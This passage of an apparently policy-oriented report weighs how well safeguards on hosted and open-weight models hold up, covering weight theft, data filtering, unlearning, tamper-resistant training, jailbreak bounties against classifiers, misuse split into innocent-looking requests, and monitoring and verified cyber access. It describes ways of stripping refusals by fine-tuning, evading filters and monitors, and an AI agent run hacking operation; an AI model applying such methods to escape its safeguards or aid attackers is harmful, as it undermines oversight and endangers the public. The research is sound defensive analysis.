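A developer can't offer safety tests of its hosted service as evidence that the download is safe, because Concordia got very different results from one model depending on whether the guardrails were on. But this was one model with one company's guardrails, so the 18 to 47 points can't serve as a general estimate of how much protection is lost when weights are downloaded. The loss would be larger for a provider with better filters and smaller for one with better refusal training.

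### When someone steals the weights

A provider's filters and bans protect the public only while the weights stay on its servers. Anyone who steals the weights can use the model in the same ways as someone who downloaded it. Stolen weights could be more dangerous than published ones, because a developer that never meant to release a model may have relied on filters instead of removing dangerous knowledge from the weights.

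An assessment of a hosted model should therefore include the chance of theft. In the earlier invented example, a strong model would cause 0.2 incidents a year when hosted and 6 as a download, with a limit of one. If the thief posts the weights online, then

expected incidents = (1 − chance of theft) × 0.2 + chance of theft × 6.

The result stays within the limit as long as the chance of theft is below about 14%. That chance accumulates over the years because the provider can't recover stolen weights. At 5% a year, the chance that someone has stolen the weights by the third year is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and expected incidents in that year come to just over one. A hosted model could therefore pass comfortably in its first year and fail in its third without any change to its filters.

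The calculation assumes that everyone gets the stolen copy. A thief might keep it private, so far fewer people could misuse the model. But if the thief is a government or a large criminal group, those few may have the skill to tamper with it thoroughly and carry out a serious attack. The provider might also miss the theft and keep reporting that its safeguards work.

Protections against theft differ from those against misuse. An example framework by METR (2025), which follows the EU's Code of Practice, includes encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored access by staff and guarding against insiders. It exempts a model from these measures if the model is inferior to at least one open-weight model already on the market. Developers should apply this exemption with care, because a model that is inferior overall may still be the best available at one dangerous task.

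How much security a hosted model needs also depends on what a thief could do with its weights. Of the safeguards in the table, only the removal of dangerous training data would still hinder a thief who could retrain the model. A provider that has removed this data well can tolerate a somewhat higher chance of theft than one that depends entirely on filters.

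## How well safeguards built into the weights resist removal

A downloaded model lacks a provider's filters and bans, so its only safeguards are those built into its weights. To publish a dangerous model under the same limit, a developer needs those safeguards to survive attempts to remove them, or at least to make removal so expensive that few people manage it.

Besides ordinary refusal training, developers have tried filtering dangerous material out of the training data, making a finished model unlearn it, and training the model to withstand later tampering. Filtering has had the best results so far, but mainly in biology.

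### What each method changes inside the model

During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns by predicting trillions of tokens of text. After each batch, the training software adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would predict that batch better. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Later stages, such as refusal training, mostly change how a model uses that knowledge.

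Developers filter the data before pretraining, usually in stages because checking trillions of tokens with a capable model would cost too much. A simple program first picks out documents that contain suspicious terms, and a classifier (a small model trained to sort text) then scores only those documents. The developer drops the ones that score above a cutoff and trains on the rest. If the filter works, training never adjusts the weights towards the dangerous facts, so the finished model has no knowledge of them to suppress.

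Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects text about the dangerous topic, along with ordinary text, and trains the model to get worse at predicting the first without getting worse at the second. Some methods also scramble the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, so that harmful text produces something close to random noise. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, describe such methods as minimising

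ordinary loss − β × harmful loss + α × remaining structure.

"Loss" measures prediction error. Ordinary loss covers refusals and general ability, and harmful loss covers answers that fulfil harmful requests. The last term penalizes useful information that remains in the activations. The developer sets β and α to decide how much each goal counts.

Tamper-resistant training usually leaves the model's knowledge in place and tries to protect its refusals. The developer copies the model, trains the copy to comply with harmful requests, as an attacker would, and records how the weights changed. The developer then adjusts the original so that it would still refuse after a similar change, and repeats the process many times. Some versions instead try to make the model self-destruct, losing its general ability if anyone trains it to comply. The model would then no longer refuse, but it would be too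 incompetent to help the attacker.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is general and covers thousands of topics. An attacker who trains the model to comply with a small set of harmful requests can therefore weaken refusals even on topics outside that set. The attacker needs no expertise in those topics because the model can already produce the answers.

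Training a model to comply doesn't give it knowledge it never had. If it has never seen how to grow a certain pathogen, it will give a confident answer that is probably wrong. The attacker has to find accurate text about the missing facts and supply it to the model. Someone who can judge the text's accuracy already has some of the expertise the model was supposed to provide.

Restoring knowledge that a model has unlearned is easier than teaching it knowledge it never had. Unlearning makes the model less likely to produce certain facts, but its weights may stay close to the values that encoded those facts. A little further training can then restore them, including facts that aren't in the new training examples. This would explain why researchers have reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples, as described earlier.

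Casper and colleagues write that an attacker can undo the safeguards of any model by training it for long enough on enough data, so developers can only hope to make the work sufficiently burdensome. But an attacker has to do that work only once, because the altered copy can be shared. If a defence raises the cost of removing a model's safeguards from $200 to $20,000, and the person who pays shares the altered copy with 1,000 others, the cost per user is about $20. Such a defence may stop a lone amateur but do little to reduce the total harm.

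### Filtering in *Deep Ignorance*

The best-known evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, some on ordinary data and others on data without text about biological threats. The filter had the two stages described above, a list of terms followed by a classifier. According to Casper and colleagues, it used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

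The filtered models knew much less about the topics the team used as a stand-in for weapons knowledge, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The team then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on biothreat-related text. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 updates to their weights and 300 million tokens of text, roughly the length of 3,000 novels. By the team's comparison, they lasted more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining.

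The protection failed when the prompt contained the missing information, for example in a document that a search tool might return, because filtering had removed the facts but not the model's ability to understand them. A provider can control what a hosted model's search tool returns, but someone running a downloaded model can give it any document they like. Filtering therefore protects best against people who wouldn't know which documents to look for, and much less against people who already have them.

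The earlier invented example, in which publishing the strong model caused six incidents a year against a limit of one, gives an idea of what this could be worth. Suppose that filtering cuts the share of helped people who succeed from 1% to 0.1%. The release would then cause 0.6 incidents and pass. But if a share *s* of the people who get help use a copy to which someone has restored the missing knowledge, then

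expected incidents = 6 × *s* + 0.6 × (1 − *s*).

The total exceeds the limit once *s* is above about 7%. So filtering could bring a dangerous download under the same limit as a hosted service, but one well-funded group could push it back over the limit by restoring the knowledge it removed and posting the result.

### Where filtering has worked less well

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, but Casper and colleagues report that the company's own worst-case study found the filtering ineffective. They suspect that success depends on the details of each filter, but they can't compare filters precisely because developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to do it. A developer's statement that it filtered the data is therefore poor evidence of safety unless tests of the finished model suggest that the filtering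 worked.

Filters miss some dangerous documents and remove some harmless ones, and both errors matter more when the dataset is huge. Suppose 100,000 of a billion documents are dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It removes 99,000 dangerous documents and about ten million harmless ones, or roughly a hundred for each dangerous one. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* also removed many harmless documents, according to Casper and colleagues. A company that sells its model to vaccine researchers might not accept that loss.

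The same hypothetical filter also misses 1,000 dangerous documents. A small model may learn little from them, but a larger one may learn much more. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, or models that learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. They also ask whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless documents, since language models are surprisingly good at piecing together facts only implied in their training data. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were small by current standards, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, with nearly 3 trillion weights, has more than 400 times as many.

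A developer may also not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

Filtering training data seems to give lasting protection when it covers a whole field of science or engineering, but it has worked less well against narrow scientific topics. This may be because a model can infer the missing material from what it knows about neighbouring topics. If so, a developer can't expect to remove one dangerous technique without also removing some of the related biology.

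### How tamper-resistant training has done in 2026

Most work on tamper resistance leaves the knowledge in the model and tries to protect its refusals. Developers have often reported that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), citing a review by Casper and colleagues, reports that independent testers found the best of them last only several hundred steps. The 10,000-step result in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the team that built the models. That team used a different method, so its result may hold up better, but the record of such claims is a good reason to want an outside test.

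Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test models and defences by a common method. They tested 21 open-weight models, most with 8 billion weights or fewer, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they tried up to 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, tampering can produce a model that answers everything badly. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the testers maximised harmfulness alone.

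An automated judge scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving higher scores when the model complied and its answers were specific and convincing. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering. Models with 7 to 8 billion weights and no special defence reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller trial, models with 32 billion and 70 billion weights were about as easy to tamper with, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model.

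The judge didn't check whether the instructions would work, so a model that lacks the relevant knowledge might still score highly with convincing nonsense. The results therefore can't show how well filtering works. Hossain and colleagues say the benchmark could also test models that lack this knowledge, but they concentrated on refusals.

The special defences made little difference to a determined attacker, and some made the model much less capable. TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, lowered the worst harmfulness score of a Llama 3 model from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any tampering, the protected model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. About eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama models from 38–46%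 to 7–9%, which is no better than guessing, since most questions have ten options. The average harmfulness of these models after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70.

Defences did better against weaker attacks. Hossain and colleagues ran an attack with at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. After they tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, it reduced the harmfulness score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama 3 model's score fell only to 0.41. Under a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every version of the two defences they had tuned.

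Another defence, CRL, helped somewhat when harmless fine-tuning accidentally weakened refusals, reducing average harmfulness after such training from 0.35 to 0.26. A developer might reasonably use it to protect honest customers while assuming it will do nothing to stop a criminal.

### What happens when the attacker keeps training

Zloczower and colleagues surveyed fifteen defences and offer an explanation for these failures. They found that each defence prepares the model for a limited attacker. Some protect against small changes to the weights or activations, others against a short simulated attack, and nothing enforces the protection after release. The developer must choose a defence before publishing the weights, while the attacker can examine them and then decide how long to train. Training the defence for longer doesn't remove this advantage, because the attacker can also train for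 longer.

To test this, they applied six of the defences to four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They trained every protected model on 9,000 harmful examples, in three passes totalling 3,375 steps. They did this at three learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. In all 72 runs on protected models, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase was 0.372 on the same kind of 0-to-1 scale, with a range of 0.022 to 0.520. In most runs harmfulness rose during the first pass, which took 1,125 steps.

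On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six protected models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected model finished at 0.528. Three passes had therefore removed almost all the benefit of every defence. Other combinations did better at the same learning rate, as the following results show. The ability scores are average accuracy on four general tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness after the attack | Ability at release | Ability after the attack |
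|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Vaccine trains a model to keep refusing while the developer disturbs its activations. The attack on it fully succeeded, making the model both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP, a self-destruction defence, reduced the attacked model's ability, but not enough to make it useless.

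VAA, which concentrates on the safety examples that a model handles worst, gave the best protection. After the attack, the protected Qwen3 did about as well as guessing on tests made up largely of four-option questions. On Zephyr, harmfulness hardly rose, but honest users would have lost more than a third of the model's accuracy before any attack, compared with the 0.664 that an unprotected Zephyr scored for ability at release. Few companies would publish a model with that handicap if their rivals' models didn't have it. Zloczower and colleagues also can't say whether VAA would withstand an even longer attack.

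The study ran each combination only once, and all the attacks used the same dataset. The results also provide little evidence about unlearning dangerous knowledge. One of the six defences began as a method for making models unlearn hazardous biology, but it was adapted for the study to suppress harmful answers in general.

### Scaling up the simulated attack

One possible remedy is to simulate a much longer attack during training. This is normally too expensive, because the developer has to run a new attack for each adjustment to the defence. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, which reduces the cost by using each simulated attack many times. PATCHER first trains a copy of the model on harmful examples for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights. For the next 1,000 steps it trains the original to minimise

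½ × loss with the recorded change added + ½ × loss without it.

The loss here is the error in predicting safe answers, so the model learns to give safe answers both as released and after the attack. PATCHER then simulates a new attack on the improved model, and it runs this cycle 15 times in total.

The main tests of the PATCHER defence used a small model with 1.5 billion weights. After 2,000 steps of harmful training, the model gave fully harmful answers to 56% of requests in one test set if it had ordinary safety training, and 18% if it was protected by PATCHER. On two other sets, PATCHER reduced the rate from 39% to 18% and from 59% to 27%. Three earlier defences, including TAR and Booster, did worse than ordinary safety training on all three sets. PATCHER preserved the model's ability to learn school mathematics from new examples, but took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long as ordinary safety training.

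These results are much better than most in TamperBench, but the attack was milder than the one used by Zloczower and colleagues. Only 200 of its 1,000 training examples were harmful, and the model processed harmful examples about 1,600 times in total, compared with 27,000 in their experiment. PATCHER's protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and depended on which data the attacker chose. With one unfamiliar dataset, PATCHER reduced the rate of harmful answers on the first test set only from 76% to 71%.

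The mathematics behind PATCHER suggests why. While training the defence, the developer has to estimate which adjustment would best protect the model after a real attack. For small learning rates, the relative error of that estimate is at most about

η × [*a* × *T*real + *b* × (*T*real − *T*simulated)],

where η is the learning rate, *T*real and *T*simulated are the numbers of steps in the two attacks, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the data. Simulating a longer attack shrinks the second term. But the attacker chooses *T*real after the release, and the first term grows with it even if the developer guesses the length exactly. This is only an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that a longer attack will succeed. It does mean that the guarantee gets weaker the longer the attacker is willing to train.

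Someone with the weights can keep trying, so more than 18% of attackers could succeed even if the model gives harmful answers only 18% of the time. Until a defence survives longer attacks by independent testers, a regulator should assume that a determined attacker will eventually get past the refusals.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to limit what its model could do instead of relying on refusals. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. Moonshot also trained a version without the cuts for comparison and published a figure for what the filtering achieved, which developers rarely do.

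On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, the models solved the following shares of the tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The released version still solved 81%, compared with 33.3% for Kimi K3. Without the cuts, the gain over Kimi K3 would have been 57.2 points, so the cuts removed about a sixth of it.

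Whether that counts as success depends on the standard. Moonshot's aim was close to the marginal-risk view, and it reports that the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's rival open model to just below it. A regulator with a fixed limit on harm would worry more about the jump from 33% to 81%.

The December test mentioned earlier is less favourable to Moonshot even on marginal risk. AISI used three new cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that on one range, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten tries and Mythos 5 in two. Ten tries are too few to show which model is better, and neither completed the hardest range.

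AISI's new cyber ranges had stronger defences than its earlier ones. The first imitated a small company's network with real-time antivirus software on every machine, and K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42 each, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). The testers had to switch off safeguards to measure what Mythos 5 could do, but they used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it through its API, and it refused nothing. An attacker therefore wouldn't need to modify the downloaded copy to get this level of help.

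The predecessor, Kimi K3, was far weaker. NIST reported that in the July tests described earlier, it never took full control of a target program in 41 attempts at one set of tasks, while the most capable models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. The July and December tests were different, so they don't measure progress exactly. But the tests and Moonshot's own figures point to a large increase in hacking ability despite the removal of cyber data.

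We can't tell from AISI's results how much the cuts to cyber training material achieved, because AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 and not with a version without the cuts. That version might have completed the hardest range, or might have done no better than K3.1 Pro. The cuts also probably came too late to be a fair test of filtering. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more training added after pretraining. Leaving cyber material out of the added training could not remove anything K3 had already learned.

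### Why biology and hacking may differ

Even filtering the training data from the start might do less against hacking than against biological weapons, because hacking overlaps with ordinary coding skill. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones. A developer could remove every document about cyberattacks, but removing the programming material as well would ruin the product for most customers.

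A model can also improve at hacking through practice. If it tries to break into a test machine, it finds out within seconds or minutes whether the attempt worked. Moonshot trained K3.1 Pro across hundreds of fields using large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In its account, Moonshot doesn't say that hacking was one of those fields, but general practice at programming and using software tools would also help a model attack a network. In biology, feedback often requires a laboratory and can take days or weeks, so a model depends much more on what people have written down. Even if a filter removes writing about hacking from the training data, a model can still learn to hack through practice.

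The prompt may also be a bigger weakness in hacking than in biological weapons. A description of a newly discovered software flaw can be short, public and enough for a skilled model to work with. Someone attempting a biological weapon would need advice on a long series of practical steps, many of which published papers leave out. A novice might find one relevant paper and still not know what to ask when an experiment fails. Helping them takes broad background knowledge, which is harder to put into a prompt.

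The evidence for this difference is still thin. *Deep Ignorance* tested small models trained from scratch on filtered data, while Moonshot added filtered training to a very large existing model. Their results could differ because of the method or the subject. The weak result for gpt-oss is also a reason not to assume that any biology filter will work. To separate the effects of method and subject, a developer would have to train large models from scratch with and without cyber data, then let outsiders try to restore the missing skill.

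For biology, a developer could publish weights trained on filtered data and keep an unfiltered version on its own servers for vetted laboratories. The public would get most of the model's abilities, and vaccine researchers at those laboratories could still use the rest. But the developer would have to pay for two pretraining runs, or at least for a final training stage in which only the hosted version learns the sensitive material.

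DeepSeek would have to decide whether to filter its training data before pretraining begins. Under its policy, it rates a model's abilities before release, but after pretraining is over. If the rating shows that an unfiltered model has too much knowledge of biology to publish, the company can retrain it from scratch, keep the weights private, or fall back on unlearning.

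## Whether monitoring can replace refusal

The provider of a hosted model can let the model answer more freely, monitor what customers do, and cut off anyone who seems to be planning a crime. Nobody can do this with a downloaded copy. Anthropic and OpenAI already do it in part for vetted security professionals, by having the model refuse less and checking the user more closely. If monitoring is as safe as refusal, a hosted model could stay under a risk limit while answering questions that a downloadable model would have to be unable to answer.

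### Three kinds of monitoring

| Method | What it sees | When it acts | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking in real time | One exchange, usually with the conversation around it | Before or during the answer | The answer itself |
| Review after the event | Logged conversations, often only those that software has flagged | Hours or days later | Later requests, and perhaps the crime |
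| Tracking an account | Many conversations by one customer | Once enough evidence has built up | The remaining steps of a long project |

Blocking in real time is closer to refusal than to surveillance, because the customer doesn't get what they asked for, whether the model or a separate filter made the decision. A provider that dropped refusal training but kept a strict filter would still be refusing. The alternative to refusal is to answer first and act later, which depends on the other two methods.

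If staff find a dangerous conversation in the logs after the model has answered, they can close the account, warn the police, improve the filters or reconsider publishing the weights, but the customer still has the answer. Detection therefore prevents harm only if the customer still needs more help from the model, or if somebody can intervene before the crime.

### How well real-time blocking works

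Most of the detailed public evidence on filters comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what the model may discuss. The rules allowed explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. The team had a language model use the rules to write many harmful and harmless conversations, then trained two filters on them. One filter read the customer's prompt. The other estimated after every token whether the complete answer would be harmful, and stopped the answer once its score crossed a threshold.

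The team then invited 405 people to break a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. A single answer would be of limited use to a novice trying to make a weapon, who would need many correct answers and couldn't check them. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got the prototype to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail that an unguarded model gives.

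One report looked like a success until the team found a software error. The filter had flagged the answer as harmful, but the service around it then let up to 128 more tokens through.

The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. An improved version refused more than 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without filters. It raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a bounty programme for this first generation found one universal jailbreak.

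Further testing showed that attackers could exploit the separation between the two filters, because some answers look harmless when checked without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with one filter that reads the answer together with the question. To reduce computation, they added a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the main model already produces as it writes. The probe checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger filter.

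In the results below, a serious flaw is an attack that got a model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half as much detail as an unguarded model gives.

| System | Computing used by the filters (first generation = 100) | Serious flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One filter for question and answer | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
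| Small filter, then large filter | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large filter | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and fairly certain, but the gain in security over the first generation is less certain. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 serious flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using substantial effort and automated tools. These filters probably stop nearly all amateurs but may not stop a well-funded team.

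Some attacks that get through also make the model's answers worse. When the team applied two such attacks to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. The team worried about this variation because a future attack might reduce the model's ability less.

This is good evidence that one company's filters work against one kind of question. It doesn't apply to every hosted service, since the filters Concordia AI tested on DeepSeek V4 Pro, described earlier, still let skilled attackers obtain a good deal of unsafe output. It is also evidence about blocking, so it is of little use for judging a service that answers first and monitors afterwards.

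### Noticing a project and stopping it

Imagine a provider that lets its model answer everything and checks each exchange afterwards. If the check has a 10% chance of recognising a harmful exchange, and each check is independent of the rest, then for a project of *n* exchanges

chance of noticing = 1 − 0.9^*n*.

The provider will notice 96% of projects that need 30 exchanges, but only 10% of those that need a single answer. Even a weak detector can catch most long projects, which is the main appeal of monitoring over refusal.

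Delays in reviewing alerts reduce the benefit of monitoring. If the offender completes ten more exchanges while staff review the alert, the provider can close the account before the 30th exchange only if the alert comes by the 19th, which happens 86% of the time. An offender running an automated agent might finish all 30 exchanges within an hour. If a review takes a day, the provider stops none of these projects, even though it still notices 96% of them.

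The assumption of independence is worse, because a detector that misses one request will often miss the next one from the same person for the same reason. If one offender in five writes in a way that the detector catches half the time, and the other four write in ways it never catches, the average is still 10% per exchange. But the provider notices only about 20% of 30-exchange projects, because extra exchanges don't help it detect the other four offenders. Applying the formula to the 10% average would overstate the protection almost fivefold.

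Dependence can also help the provider. Thirty questions may each look innocent but together form an obvious pattern, which a check of the whole account could catch even if checks of single exchanges never would.

Offenders can also open more accounts. If the provider closes an account after each exchange it recognises and the offender opens another, a 30-exchange project takes about four accounts on average under the original independent checks (1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9). That is a nuisance if an account needs only an email address, but a serious obstacle if each one needs a different person's passport. Spreading the work over several accounts also hides the pattern, unless the provider can link them by matching payment details, devices or questions.

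In the earlier invented example, the safeguards on a hosted service let 2% of offenders through. To match refusal there, monitoring would have to stop 98% of 30-exchange projects before the last exchange. A provider that acted instantly would need to recognise about 13% of harmful exchanges to do this, again assuming independence. With the ten-exchange delay, it would need to recognise about 19%. Monitoring can't match refusal against a crime that needs only one answer, however high the detection rate, because the offender has the answer before anyone checks it.

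These figures are based on the assumption that a project is harmless if the offender misses the last exchange. That assumption favors monitoring, because the first 20 answers might be most of what a capable person needed.

### Misuse spread over innocent-looking requests

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested what happens when offenders hide a project by splitting it up. They wanted questions that a weak model without safeguards would usually get wrong and a well-guarded one would refuse, so they generated 4,800 candidates and kept 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, along with some on hacking. A simulated offender then used the weak model to break each biology question into harmless-looking parts, sent these to a strong model in up to 12 requests, and had the weak model combine the answers.

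The table gives the share of the biology questions that the offender got right with each approach.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak tested | Question split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting made the biggest difference for GPT-5, which resisted the other methods best. On the other three models, an ordinary jailbreak did at least as well. Some of the correct answers would have been lucky guesses, and choosing the right option is much easier than making a weapon. Developers have since replaced all four models. But the results are as much a problem for refusal as for monitoring, because a model can refuse nearly every openly harmful request and still help someone who never makes one.

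Brown and colleagues then tried to detect the offender. They measured detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Guessing would score 0.5. When it judged prompts one at a time, Llama Guard, a small filter model from Meta, scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split questions. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.76 on split questions.

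Judging whole accounts instead of single prompts improved detection, at least with a more capable detector. For each simulated user, the system selected up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from a history of up to 400 and judged them together. With the larger Llama 3 70B as the judge, the score rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for accounts. The trained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. A simpler system that read only the most recent prompts failed when the offender hid harmful prompts among many harmless ones. The system that kept the most suspicious prompts did better, though enough harmless requests still increased its false alarms.

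The experiment assumed that the provider could trace each request to one person. Offenders who change accounts would make this harder. Real customers are also more varied than the simulated ones.

Even a much better detector would be hard to act on. If 100 of a service's million accounts belong to offenders, a detector that catches 90% of offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 90 offenders and about 10,000 honest customers. The provider can't ban them all, so it has to either have staff read private conversations, which takes time, or raise the threshold and miss more offenders. A mistaken ban could also make a company lose a service that its whole business uses, whereas a customer loses only one answer when a filter makes a mistake.

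Reports of real misuse suggest that offenders do split their work into separate requests. Brown and colleagues describe an OpenAI report from February 2025 on people who used its models to get remote jobs under false identities. The fraudulent applicants asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as thousands of honest applicants do. The person who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about ammunition, exploding targets and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A provider that reported everyone who asked such questions would mostly report people with lawful purposes, such as hunting or planning a party.

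Hacking leaves a clearer trail. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) says that Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords and keys from one session to the next. Such an operation gives a monitor many exchanges to examine, but it may also complete them faster than a human can review them.

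The misuse cases that companies report show that monitoring sometimes works, but they can't be used to calculate a detection rate because nobody knows how many similar projects went unnoticed.

### Verified access for security professionals

Refusal is a particular burden in cybersecurity, as Hugging Face's investigators found. A company that has repaired a flaw may also want to attack its own system to test the repair. Anthropic says in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models have safeguards that "block most cyber work", and that it is still trying to reduce false alarms for people writing secure software.

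van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes running into these safeguards. In the middle of a session in September, a filter classified the work as hacking, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped its answer, and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. The filters examine everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can set them off without typing anything suspicious. Van de Meer applied for verified access and completed the process the same day. For this user the cost of refusal was an interruption and an identity check, but people without a professional record or suitable papers may find it harder to qualify.

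OpenAI made a similar move in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the company as putting less weight on restricting what its models do and more on verifying who uses them. Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026) reported that the programme was expanding from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

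By May it had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with two requests. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write a working attack for a known flaw, while the version for verified defenders wrote it. The defenders' version refused to run that attack against a live target, and only GPT-5.5-Cyber went ahead. GPT-5.5-Cyber is for specialists such as people hired to test a company's defences. In exchange for this access, OpenAI requires stronger verification, limits the approved uses and monitors for misuse.

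OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The levels therefore offer roughly the same ability with different amounts of refusal. At the middle level, OpenAI still blocks requests to steal passwords, deploy malicious software or break into other people's systems.

The French trade publication LeMagIT says Anthropic's programme offers models without their filters in exchange for closer surveillance (*Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program*, 2026), but Anthropic itself promises only "reduced" blocking. Since October, the programme has had three levels, and security teams apply for the one that suits their work.

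Vetting probably improves safety in these programmes more than monitoring does. It reduces the number of people who try to cause harm, which is the first term in the formula for expected incidents. If 1,000 would-be offenders use a public service and its safeguards let 2% through, 20 of them get help. Removing the safeguards for everybody would help all 1,000. If only five offenders pass vetting, removing the safeguards for vetted users adds five to the 20, even without monitoring.

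The figure of five is a guess, since OpenAI's announcement has no data on misuse by verified users. A professional who turns to crime might also be more dangerous than an amateur. If professionals were ten times as likely to carry out a successful attack, five of them would do as much harm as 50 amateurs. Monitoring is most useful for verified users, because the provider knows who they are and can watch a few thousand accounts much more closely than a few hundred million. A ban is also a greater loss to someone who has only one professional identity.

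Stolen accounts are another weakness, because whoever takes over a vetted account gets the permissive model without being vetted. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins, and organisations can confirm that they already have such protection.

Replacing refusal with monitoring looks less attractive for biological weapons than for hacking. A laboratory project can take months, which gives a monitor more time than a hacking operation does. But closing an account doesn't erase what the person has learned, so stopping the project would usually depend on the police finding the person and acting in time. A missed offender could also do far more damage than a hacker. A provider might reasonably answer requests from vetted vaccine researchers and monitor their use, while still blocking such requests from everyone else.

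### The cost in privacy

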